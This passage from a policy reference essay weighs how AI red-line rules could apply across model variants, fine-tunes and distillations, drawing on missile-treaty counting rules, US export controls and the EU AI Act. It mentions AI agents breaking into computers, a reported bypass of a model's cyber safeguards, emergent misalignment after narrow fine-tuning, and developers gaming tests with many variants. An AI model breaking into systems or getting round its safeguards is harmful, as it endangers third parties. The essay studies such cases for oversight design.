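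Testers can sometimes measure these probabilities without waiting for the output to appear. They can calculate a prompt's chance of producing an exact harmful text, which may be one in 100 million, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive fragment of the text. Jones and colleagues convert such probabilities into scores, fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, and extend the line to the number of queries expected after release. They assume that the highest scores follow a pattern from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

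In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁸ of producing the forbidden text, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Under the assumed relationship, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves the exponent. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 a probability of 10⁻¹. Testers who almost never saw the behavior in 1,000 prompts could therefore predict that the worst of 100,000 would trigger it 10% of the time.

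Small errors in the test grow in the same way. If the worst of the 1,000 prompts had scored 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been about 1%. Fitting the line to ten prompts makes the method depend less on any one of them, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts remain sensitive to which prompts the test contains.

The forecast also goes wrong if real users ask different kinds of questions from those in the test. A sample of ordinary bookkeeping tasks would not show what the model does when told to recover invoices "by whatever means work", unless the sample included something similar. Agents are harder to forecast because a break-in can take thousands of forms and depends on how the target's computer responds, so the probability of any one text can't represent them all. A forecast that a breach is likely would be a good reason to demand more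 testing before release, but weak evidence for a conviction, because the breach has not happened.

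## Can one tested variant count against a whole model family?

The open model that the bookkeeping firm downloaded is probably one of several variants. Its developer may offer the same design in three sizes, publish a new checkpoint every few months and sell a version with stricter filters. If testers prove that one variant breaks into computers more often than the rule allows, people would keep using the others while they are tested, which could take months. Rather than wait for those tests, the adjudicator could presume that the other variants have the same fault until the developer shows otherwise.

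Nuclear arms control has used rules of this kind since the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to limit each other's missiles and warheads, but neither would let the other look inside every missile. Their negotiators therefore agreed that a fact about one missile would count against every missile of the same type.

### Counting missiles by type

One missile can carry several warheads and send each to a different target. Each warhead travels in a reentry vehicle, a shell that protects it as it falls through the atmosphere. Reentry vehicles that can be aimed at separate targets are called MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles). A satellite photograph can show a silo but not how many warheads are under the missile's nose cone.

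SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979, relied on flight tests instead, because each side could watch the other's from a distance. Under the treaty (Federation of American Scientists, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1979), if a country had ever tested a missile type with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), every missile of that type counted as having MIRVs, even if other tests had used only one reentry vehicle. A similar rule applied to launchers. In the Derazhnya and Pervomaysk areas of the Soviet Union, the treaty counted every launcher for intercontinental missiles as a MIRV launcher.

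The resulting count could be well above the number of warheads deployed. The United States had tested its Minuteman III with seven reentry vehicles but had never deployed it with more than three. This mattered less than it might have because SALT II's main limits applied to launchers and bombers, not to warheads.

Under SALT II, every aircraft of a heavy bomber type counted as a heavy bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The other side had to be able to check these features by "national technical means", in practice satellites and similar equipment, without boarding the aircraft. For example, the Soviet Union promised that within six months of the treaty's entry into force it would give such features to 31 Myasishchev bombers that it used as tankers. Neither the United States nor the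 Soviet Union ratified the treaty, but both observed it until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

START I, which the two countries signed in 1991, limited warheads as well as missiles, but it counted warheads by missile type rather than one by one. Under the treaty text that the Federation of American Scientists publishes, each existing missile type has an agreed number of warheads, and every deployed missile of that type counts as carrying that number. A missile of a new type counts as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles that its owner has tested on that type. If a test missile performs the maneuver for aiming and releasing a reentry vehicle, that counts as one vehicle even if the missile releases nothing.

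A country could have cheated by testing a large missile with only a few warheads and adding more later. For most new types, START I therefore set a minimum warhead count based on throw-weight (roughly, the payload a missile can deliver). The parties took 40% of the missile's throw-weight, divided it by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on a new type, and rounded down. For a missile with a throw-weight of 3,000 kg and a lightest vehicle of 130 kg, the calculation would give 1,200 / 130 = 9.2, so the missile would count as carrying at least nine warheads even if its owner had tested it with four.

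New START, signed in 2010, dropped this method for missiles. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the treaty counted the actual number of reentry vehicles on each deployed missile. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry.

The same weapons can be counted very differently under the three treaties. Suppose the United States has 50 missiles of a type attributed with ten warheads each, but an inspection would find only six on each missile. It also has ten bombers, each equipped for 12 long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

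| Method | 50 missiles | 10 bombers |
|---|---|---|
| Full inspection | 50 × 6 = 300 warheads | 10 × 12 = 120 cruise missiles |
| SALT II | 50 MIRV launchers | 10 bombers with cruise missiles |
| START I | 50 × 10 = 500 warheads | 10 × 10 = 100 warheads |
| New START | 50 × 6 = 300 warheads | 10 × 1 = 10 warheads |

START I's figure for the missiles is 200 too high, but it is a useful upper limit because the treaty also barred both sides from deploying more warheads on a missile than the number attributed to it. Its figure for the bombers is too low because the negotiators agreed to count each of the first 150 American bombers of this kind as carrying ten warheads. New START's figure is exact for the missiles but far too low for the bombers. Because of this undercount, a critic at the New Paradigms Forum doubted, in *The “New START” Agreement*, that the treaty would necessarily reduce deployed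 warheads at all.

More accurate counts required more intrusive verification. SALT II needed little beyond satellites and observation of the other side's tests. START I added inspectors on the ground. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* describes monitors at missile factories and a ban, with a few exceptions, on encrypting the data that a missile transmits during a test. A country's list could include up to 300 monitors at once. New START's exact count depended on inspectors who could visit a base and look at individual missiles.

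That dependence became a weakness. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen that November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

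### The dispute over the 9M729

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was closer to a red line than any of these agreements, because it set a ban instead of a quota. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to have no ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. If one missile met that definition, the treaty banned every missile of its type.

In 2014 the US State Department accused Russia of violating the ban with a ground-launched cruise missile, and repeated the finding every year until 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), the department concluded that the treaty prohibited all missiles of that type and all launchers of the type Russia had used to fire it.

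In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, described the alleged tests of the missile, the 9M729. He said Russia had first flown it well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 km from a mobile one. The treaty allowed long flights from a fixed test launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, so each set of tests could look legal on its own. But if Russia had used the same missile in both and meant it for use on land, the long flights showed that it had a forbidden range, and the type rule extended the ban to every 9M729.

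Russia acknowledged that it had the missile but denied that it could fly that far. In January 2019 its defense ministry displayed what it said was the missile's launch container and gave the maximum range as 480 km. It described the 9M729 as an older missile upgraded with a heavier warhead. The display could not settle the dispute, because a missile's range cannot be determined from its container. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, and Trump gave Russia's violation as the reason, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

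The two governments were arguing about whether any 9M729 missile had a forbidden range. If one did, the rule banned all of them, but somebody had to establish that first. By then this was very difficult, because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, no court had the power to decide, and the United States kept much of its evidence secret.

A rule about AI model families would have the same limitation. A presumption about the other variants does not help if the developer denies that the first variant broke in, or blames the testers' scaffold. An AI dispute should be easier to resolve, though, if the adjudicator can get the weights. The United States could not obtain a 9M729 and fly it until the fuel ran out, but an adjudicator can run a model again with the same tools and prompts while both sides watch.

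### A presumption for model families

None of these treaties mentions AI. The presumption that follows, its criteria and the ways to rebut it are this reference's own inference from the missile rules. In its simplest form, it would read: **if testing proves that one variant breaches the red line, the adjudicator presumes that the developer's other variants of the same type breach it too, until the developer shows otherwise.**

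The presumption should only count against a model family. A clean test of one variant should not clear the others, just as a test with one reentry vehicle did not cancel a test with several under SALT II. A single MIRV test proves that engineers have built a missile that can release several warheads, but a single break-in in a laboratory proves much less about a set of weights. The trigger should therefore be a proven rate of break-ins above the limit.

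How much one variant reveals about another depends on how they differ. When two versions differ only in their **safeguards**, they share the same weights, so a finding against the weights covers both and no presumption is necessary. A finding against a deployed system may not carry over, because the other version's safeguard may prevent the behavior. Like the visible features on the Soviet tankers, that safeguard could exempt the version, but it should do so only if it stops the break-ins and stays in place. A filter on the developer's own servers might qualify, but a removable filter that comes with published weights would not.

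**Later checkpoints** share most of their training with earlier ones. OpenAI acted on a similar presumption after the Hugging Face attack, when it stopped using all models derived from the research model, apparently because of their origin rather than anything each had done. But checkpoints from the same run can still differ in the relevant behavior. For example, Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping a narrow fine-tuning run earlier usually avoided the wider misalignment.

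For **smaller versions**, the presumption is weakest when the large model failed, because a small model may not be skilled enough to break in. It is stronger when the smallest version failed, because if that version can get past a login page when ordered to, the larger ones very probably can too. This argument covers only skill. A larger model might be less inclined to break in because it might be better at noticing that it has no permission.

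### What would make a "type"

Having the same developer is not enough reason to count one model's failure against another. In AISI's simulated attacks, GPT-6 Astra would have exceeded a 10% limit, but GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 would not. A presumption covering all OpenAI models would have counted Astra's failure against both older models.

The missile treaties used measurements to decide whether a modified missile was a new type, and the thresholds depended on what a country could gain from the classification. SALT II allowed each side only one new type of intercontinental missile, so a country wanted its modified missiles to count as old. The negotiators therefore agreed that a missile was new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5%. Under START I, a new type could have its own number of attributed warheads, so a country might want a slightly modified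 missile to count as new. Most of the thresholds were therefore higher, such as 10% for length or launch weight. An increase in throw-weight had to reach 21% and come with a change in the length of the first stage. According to the Federation of American Scientists' analysis, the intention was to prevent countries from obtaining new-type status without significant engineering and flight-testing.

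Like a country under START I, a developer whose model has failed a test would benefit from having a variant count as a new type, because the old finding would not apply to it. The threshold for a new type should therefore be high. One possible criterion is that a variant belongs to the old type if its developer started from the same trained weights and has since used less than, say, 10% of the original amount of computation on further training. If the original run took 10²⁶ operations, a checkpoint with another 2 × 10²⁴ operations of training would stay in the type, whatever name the developer gave it. The 10% is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that behavior tends to change at that point or any other.

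A test based on descent would miss smaller versions that the developer trained from scratch. These could count as the same type if their later training used the same tasks and rewards. If that training sometimes rewarded probing outside systems, as part of the research model's training did, another model trained on the same tasks could have learned to do the same. The share of weights that differ would be a poor criterion, because adding a LoRA can change what a model does while leaving every original weight unchanged.

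Training also produces many checkpoints that nobody intends to use, and registering them all would be pointless. START I dealt with a similar problem by exempting prototypes, meaning missiles of a new type that a country had not deployed and had flown no more than 20 times. Copying this exemption for unreleased models would be a mistake, because the model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased. A better exemption would end as soon as a developer connects a checkpoint to tools that could reach somebody else's computer, even by accident.

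### Who declares the type

The developer would have to declare which models belong to the same family, since outsiders usually can't tell how it trained them. The missile treaties also relied on the owner's declarations. Under START I, each side declared its weapon types in a shared database and chose the features that would distinguish one kind of bomber from another. It then showed these features to the other side, which could object in a joint commission.

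A developer has an incentive to call its next model a minor variant if the last one passed its test, and a new model if the last one failed. An AI register should therefore require the developer to declare whether a model is a variant or new before anyone tests it. The entry could list the weights the developer started from, the stages of later training, the computing power used for each, and a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the model file). The adjudicator would also need the right to compare the entry with the training logs, and false declarations would need a separate penalty.

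The hash identifies one exact file but doesn't measure how similar two files are. If a developer changes a single weight slightly, the hash changes completely, although the model may behave the same. Changes to missiles are easier to detect because a longer missile needs a longer container, which a satellite or an inspector can see. A retrained model looks the same from outside and may keep the same name. Checking a developer's declaration would therefore require access inside the company, which makes the rule's demands more like New START's than SALT II's, but without New START's exactness.

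### How a developer could rebut the presumption

The most direct rebuttal is to test the sibling under the same conditions. If the limit is a 1% break-in rate, each variant needs about 300 independent runs without a break-in. A family of 20 would need 6,000 runs, which a large company could easily afford if the tasks are short.

But variants are easy to make, and a developer can keep making them until one passes by luck. Suppose every variant breaks in on 2% of runs, twice the limit. The probability that a given variant completes 300 runs without a break-in is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.23%.

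| Variants tested | Chance that at least one passes 300 runs | Chance that at least one passes 600 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23% | 0.0005% |
| 20 | 4.6% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.5% |

A developer can produce 1,000 slightly different sets of weights to see which one passes, whereas a country could not have built 1,000 versions of an intercontinental missile to do the same. The rule should therefore require more clean runs as the developer tries more variants, including those it abandons. In this example, doubling the runs is enough for 1,000 variants. It would not be enough if the developer trained each variant on the test, so the adjudicator should also keep some tasks secret.

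The developer could also try to show that the tendency to break in came from one stage of training. If it succeeds, it has a good case that the first failure shouldn't count against a checkpoint saved before that stage. This requires reliable training records and some understanding of why the model misbehaved, and developers often lack that understanding.

START I suggests that the change should also be hard to undo. The treaty let each side get credit for removing warheads from some existing missile types by lowering the number attributed to each missile. If the reduction was more than two per missile, the country had to destroy the platform that held the reentry vehicles and install a new one, so that it couldn't keep the empty places for later. A developer who wants credit for a safer variant should likewise show that the old behavior does not come back under a different prompt or after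 a little more training. This is hard to show for published weights, because other people can train them further.

### How much weight the presumption can bear

The most serious objection is that a small change to a model can remove a behavior or create it. Fitting a missile with more warheads takes new hardware, and usually flight tests that other countries can observe. By contrast, Dubiński and colleagues needed only narrow fine-tuning to make GPT-4o give misaligned answers under a coding prompt that had produced none before. Testing either version with that prompt would have given a false picture of the other.

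The presumption can still be useful, depending on how often siblings of a failing variant also fail. A regulator could measure that by testing every member of several families. If nine in ten siblings also failed, the presumption would save a lot of testing and be wrong about only one sibling in ten. If only three in ten did, most of the siblings it penalized would have passed, and the regulator would do better to test each one.

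A mistake also does more harm under a red line than it did with missiles. Counting 200 warheads that did not exist was acceptable under START I because they only used up part of a quota, which both sides had negotiated with the counting rule in mind. A red line has no quota, so if six of a family's ten variants would fail, a presumption against all ten takes four acceptable models away from the people who use them.

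For that reason, the presumption seems better suited to temporary measures than to penalties. An adjudicator could order the developer to suspend the siblings, or run them without network access, until the developer has tested them, and could set a deadline for ruling on the results. The adjudicator should not fine the developer for a sibling until somebody has tested it. Suspension would work for models on the developer's own servers, but the adjudicator could do little more than warn people not to use weights that the bookkeeping firm and thousands of others have already downloaded.

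## Do fine-tuned and distilled models inherit the rule for their source?

The bookkeeping firm can train its downloaded model further on old invoices and rename it. A competitor can distill the model by training a smaller one on its answers. If an adjudicator has ruled against the original weights, both firms will say the ruling concerned a different model. The presumption for model families doesn't settle this, because it covers only variants that one developer made and declared, and neither firm is that developer.

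Export control law has an older version of this problem. A government that restricts a component or a software program must decide whether the restriction still applies when a foreign company builds the item into a product, or only uses it to make the product. US law has a separate rule for each case.

### Inside the product, or used to make it

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, are the main US rules on exporting goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. According to the bureau's *Items subject to the EAR*, the regulations cover everything in the United States and everything of US origin anywhere in the world. Under the **de minimis rule**, they also cover a foreign product that contains more than a small share of controlled US material.

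To find the share, an exporter divides the value of the controlled US content by the value of the whole product, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explains. The usual limit is 25%, according to the text reproduced by Chan Robles, an online law library. For destinations such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba, it is 10%, according to Shipping Solutions, a seller of export software. A foreign program that sells for $1,000 and contains $200 worth of controlled American code has a share of 20%, which is within the 25% limit but over the 10% limit. If its maker raises the price to $2,500 without changing the code, the share falls to 8%, which is within both limits.

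The calculation does not count American technology or source code that a company uses to design or produce its software as part of that software. The **foreign direct product rule** covers some of these cases. It applies to certain foreign products with little or no US content if they were made directly with specified US technology or software, or in a plant that is a direct product of such technology. The destination or buyer must also fall under one of the rule's branches, such as the one for Russia and Belarus.

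Whether a fine-tuned model inherits the rule for its source depends mostly on what it contains, because it still consists largely of the source model. A distilled model, called the student, contains none of the source's weights but gets some of its ability from them, so the question is how it was made.

### A control on weights that nobody enforced

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department tried to control model weights directly. Its AI Diffusion Rule mainly covered advanced chips, but it also added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the list of controlled technology. The law firm Faegre Drinker describes these as closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

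Weights that anyone can download were exempt, as Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes a second exemption, for any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If somebody had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model trained with fewer would have been exempt from the control. Guarding a weaker model achieves little when anyone can download a stronger one, at least if computing power is a fair measure of strength.

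Under this wording, a fine-tuned version of a controlled closed model would have stayed under control as long as it remained unpublished, because further training can only add to the number of operations. Private versions of open models are a harder case for any rule of this kind. Suppose a company downloaded the largest open model, trained it slightly further and kept the result private. If the rule counts only total operations, the new model would be just above the published one, so a trivial amount of training would turn public technology into controlled technology. Drafters who borrow the formula should provide for this case, perhaps by counting only the operations since publication.

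The rule also had its own direct product rule for weights made abroad. It warned American cloud companies about foreign companies' US subsidiaries that rent computers to train an advanced model and then receive the weights.

Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that the Trump administration was rescinding the rule. The text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the formal rescission removed both the category for model weights and the direct product rule that went with it.

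### The order on Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, that text had still not been repealed, but the Commerce Department used other powers to restrict two models by name, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains on the legal site Mondaq that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was the public version. Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that it refused or redirected risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, sometimes by passing them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos lacked some of these safeguards and was available only to a small group of cyberdefenders, infrastructure companies and researchers.

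Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after Fable became available. The law firm Mayer Brown, also writing on Mondaq, describes it as a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company said it had no technical way to block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

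The government was concerned that Fable's safeguards could fail. According to press reports that Mayer Brown summarizes, a US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. The bypass reportedly gave access to the model's full cyber abilities, including finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working attack code. If so, anyone could obtain abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted users of Mythos.

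The letter cited two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the concern about military intelligence users a factual basis, but found no precedent for using that power to require a license for every foreign person, whatever their country.

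Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed both the facts and the standard. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration it reviewed, the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic added that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities, though it expected someone eventually would.

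Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, releases would essentially stop across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

Anthropic was defending its own product, and the letter contained no technical details to compare with Anthropic's account. But Anthropic's comparison with other models is a useful control, and if the comparison is accurate, the demonstration shows little about Fable.

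On 26 June, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement, but only for Mythos. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos for a set of US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. So for four days, Anthropic could give some foreign nationals Mythos without a license, but still needed one to give them Fable, which had more safeguards. The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

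By then a customer, Legion LegalTech, had sued. Legion is a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, and its developers are Canadians working from Canada. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, it told the court that it had instantly lost the tool at the center of its development work. It asked the court to set the order aside, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* notes that Anthropic was not a party. Lifting the restrictions ended the interruption to Legion's work but left it unclear whether the department may impose such restrictions again.

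### From the weights to access

According to Mayer Brown, the order was new in two ways. If the controlled item was the model itself, this was the first time the department had treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department also treated remote use of a model as an export.

Weights are exported when the file goes abroad or a foreigner receives it. Someone who uses Fable through an API, the interface through which other programs send it requests, receives only its answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the Bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill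 as a sign that the Bureau did not already have that power.

The word "technology" is also a problem because US export law defines it as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify one. The regulations do list "models" among the forms of technology, but that word has been there since at least 1996, long before Claude existed.

Mayer Brown also considers a narrower reading possible, that the department may have been concerned with the attack code these particular models could produce and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. The rule would then apply to something close to a deployed system, judged by what its users can get out of it.

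Because Fable and Mythos share weights, it is hard to say what the order applied to. If it applied to the weights, covering both products made sense. If it applied to the deployed system, Fable's extra safeguards should have counted in its favor, and a way around them would have revealed nothing about the safeguards on Mythos. Neither reading explains why the government eased the requirement first for Mythos, the less protected version. The exemption of 26 June is easier to understand as a decision about people, in which the government trusted certain organizations and their foreign employees with the riskier configuration before it trusted foreigners in general with the safer one.

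Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check model names, aliases and fallback settings, because their software might be calling one of the suspended models indirectly. Fable passed some requests to Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover, so a single conversation could include answers from both a restricted and an unrestricted model.

A foreign company cannot copy a model's weights through an API, but it can collect the model's answers and train a student model on them. A rule that covers only the weights would not apply to this, but if access counts as an export, the company needs a license before it can collect any answers.

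### Three descendants of one model

Suppose a closed model was trained with 10²⁶ operations, and testers have proved that its weights exceed a red line's limit on how often a model may break into computers. One developer makes an exact **copy** and renames it. A second produces a **fine-tune** by training the weights for another 10²⁴ operations. A third uses 10²⁴ operations to train a **student** from random weights on the source model's answers.

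The export rules suggest a content test and a production test, and the red line itself suggests a test of behavior:

| | Copy | Fine-tune | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Content:** does the source make up more than 25% of it? | Yes, 100% | Yes, 99% by computing power | No, 0% |
| **Production:** did somebody use the source to make it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Behavior:** does it break in more often than the limit under the same conditions? | Yes | Unknown without a test | Unknown without a test |

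The 99% is 10²⁶ divided by the total of 1.01 × 10²⁶, which measures content by training compute. Export law measures content by value, and on that basis a fine-tune of a free model might have no measurable content from its source. Counting unchanged weights would be no better, since full fine-tuning can change nearly all of them slightly. Training compute seems the most sensible of the three measures, and EU guidance on modified models also compares amounts of training. But the last 1% of the training may be what taught the model to break in, or what stopped it from doing so.

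The Diffusion Rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A threshold like this would cover only the fine-tune, at 1.01 × 10²⁶, because the source and its copy are exactly at the limit and the student was trained with 10²⁴.

The production test covers all three models but has no natural end. A student's answers can train another student, and answers that people post on the web can end up in the training data of almost any later model. A minimum share of the training data would be a poor cutoff. If the student learns from 10 trillion fragments of text and a billion of them come from the source, the share is only 0.01%, but that billion could include thousands of worked examples of break-ins. Restricting the test to *direct* products, as US law does, stops the chain after one step. But a developer could evade that restriction by training a throwaway model on the source's answers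 and then training the real product on the throwaway model's answers.

The behavior test is the best fit for a red line on conduct. It requires no new work for the copy, but the fine-tune needs its own test because a little more training can remove misbehavior or create it, as happened in the experiments with insecure code.

The behavior of a distilled model, or student, is harder to predict. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment also spread this way, but the effect did not appear when the two models came from different base models. Training on harmless-looking answers is therefore less likely to give a student that starts from fresh weights a tendency to break in. The student could still learn this from answers that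 openly demonstrate a break-in. It may also learn the skill without the source's habit of refusing, if its developer kept only the answers in which the source complied.

If a model is derived from one that crossed a red line, that is a better reason to test it than to assume it crosses the line too. An adjudicator could extend an order against the original model to copies immediately and require prompt testing of any fine-tuned version. For a distilled model, evidence that its developer had collected the original's answers about intrusion would be a stronger reason to test than distillation alone.

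### Proving descent

Someone still has to establish which model descends from which, and a developer who wants to escape a ruling will not volunteer that information. Investigators who have both models' weights can compare them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, calculates how unlikely the similarities between two models would be if each had started from its own random weights. Among 210 pairs drawn from 21 open models, the tests correctly identified every related pair. They would not link the distilled student to its source, though, because the student did start from its own random weights.

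Other methods need only a model's answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena checked whether a model's outputs resembled those of its suspected source more closely than unrelated models' outputs did. In tests on more than 600 models, the method found 80% to 90% of the descendants, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were real descendants. The largest model tested had four billion parameters, far fewer than the models a red line would mainly concern.

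With those error rates, a match would also be weaker evidence in a wide search, where few of the models tested are descendants. Suppose a method detects 85% of descendants and wrongly flags 2% of unrelated models. If 500 of 1,000 models are descendants, it flags 425 of them and 10 others, so 98% of its matches are correct. If only 10 are descendants, it flags eight or nine of them and about 20 others, so about 70% of its matches are false. An adjudicator should therefore have another reason to suspect a particular model before relying on such a match.

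In practice, disputes over whether one model derives from another have been difficult to resolve. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derived from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, citing a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in their weights. Huawei denied building the model on another company's. The correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how highly unrelated models score on the same measure.

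Claims of distillation are even harder to verify because the models need not share any weights. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Both accounts could explain the same similarities between the models. To tell deliberate copying from ordinary web scraping, an adjudicator would need evidence from both companies: the source developer's records of who requested which answers, and the student model's training data.

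### The November 2026 chip rule

The Commerce Department's latest rule is based on who gets the computing power, so regulators don't need to trace a model's descent to apply it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides significant remote computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The Bureau says it aims to make it harder for these companies to train advanced models on American chips. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

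A company cannot easily avoid the rule by using another firm as an intermediary. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers who train or provide models for a company from one of these countries. Holland & Knight adds that a supplier who has reason to know of such a use cannot rely on the de minimis rule for a foreign product that contains the chips.

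This test doesn't depend on how the model behaves or on whether a Chinese company trains it from scratch, fine-tunes an American model or distills one. An American company could train a model that breaks into computers without coming under this part of the rule, while a Chinese company might need a license to get the computers to train a harmless one. That is reasonable for a rule about strategic competition, but the test would be a poor substitute for a red line.

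The rule treats computing capacity as significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", the Bureau's measure of chip power. Nvidia's H100 chip rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, these chips would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations used to train the source model. They could complete the fine-tuning or train the distilled student model in about 39 days.

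## Which unit do EU, Californian and Chinese rules regulate?

Export controls restrict who may receive chips, weights or access. Under the main laws written for AI itself, the European Union regulates two units, systems and models, as products on a market. California regulates the companies that train the largest models, and China regulates services offered to the public. None of these laws contains the hypothetical rule against unauthorized entry, but their drafters all had to choose which unit to regulate.

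### Systems and models in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives most of its duties to "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops a system or a model, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The bookkeeping firm would therefore be the provider of its agent even though another company trained the weights. If the firm built the agent only for its own use, it would be both provider and deployer.

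The Act's text, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. For general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, it mentions only placing on the market. The Act defines "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model", so the boundary between systems and models is less clear than this wording suggests. More generally, Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model".

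Article 5 contains the Act's outright bans, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats as red lines. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and cover certain systems for manipulation, exploitation, social control and surveillance, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Each ban forbids placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. Article 5 therefore regulates systems and applies to whoever supplies or uses them, so weights on their own cannot breach it.

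Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties. They must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act thus requires providers to manage the risks of these models, but its bans apply to systems and don't forbid any behavior by the model itself.

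### A ban that depends on what a system can produce

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two bans to Article 5 that come closer to a red line on behavior. They cover systems that generate sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026).

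Almost any capable image generator could produce such material if somebody tried hard enough, so the drafters had to say when that ability puts a system in breach. A provider may not supply the system if producing the material is its intended purpose. Otherwise, an accuser has to show two things:

- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
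- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

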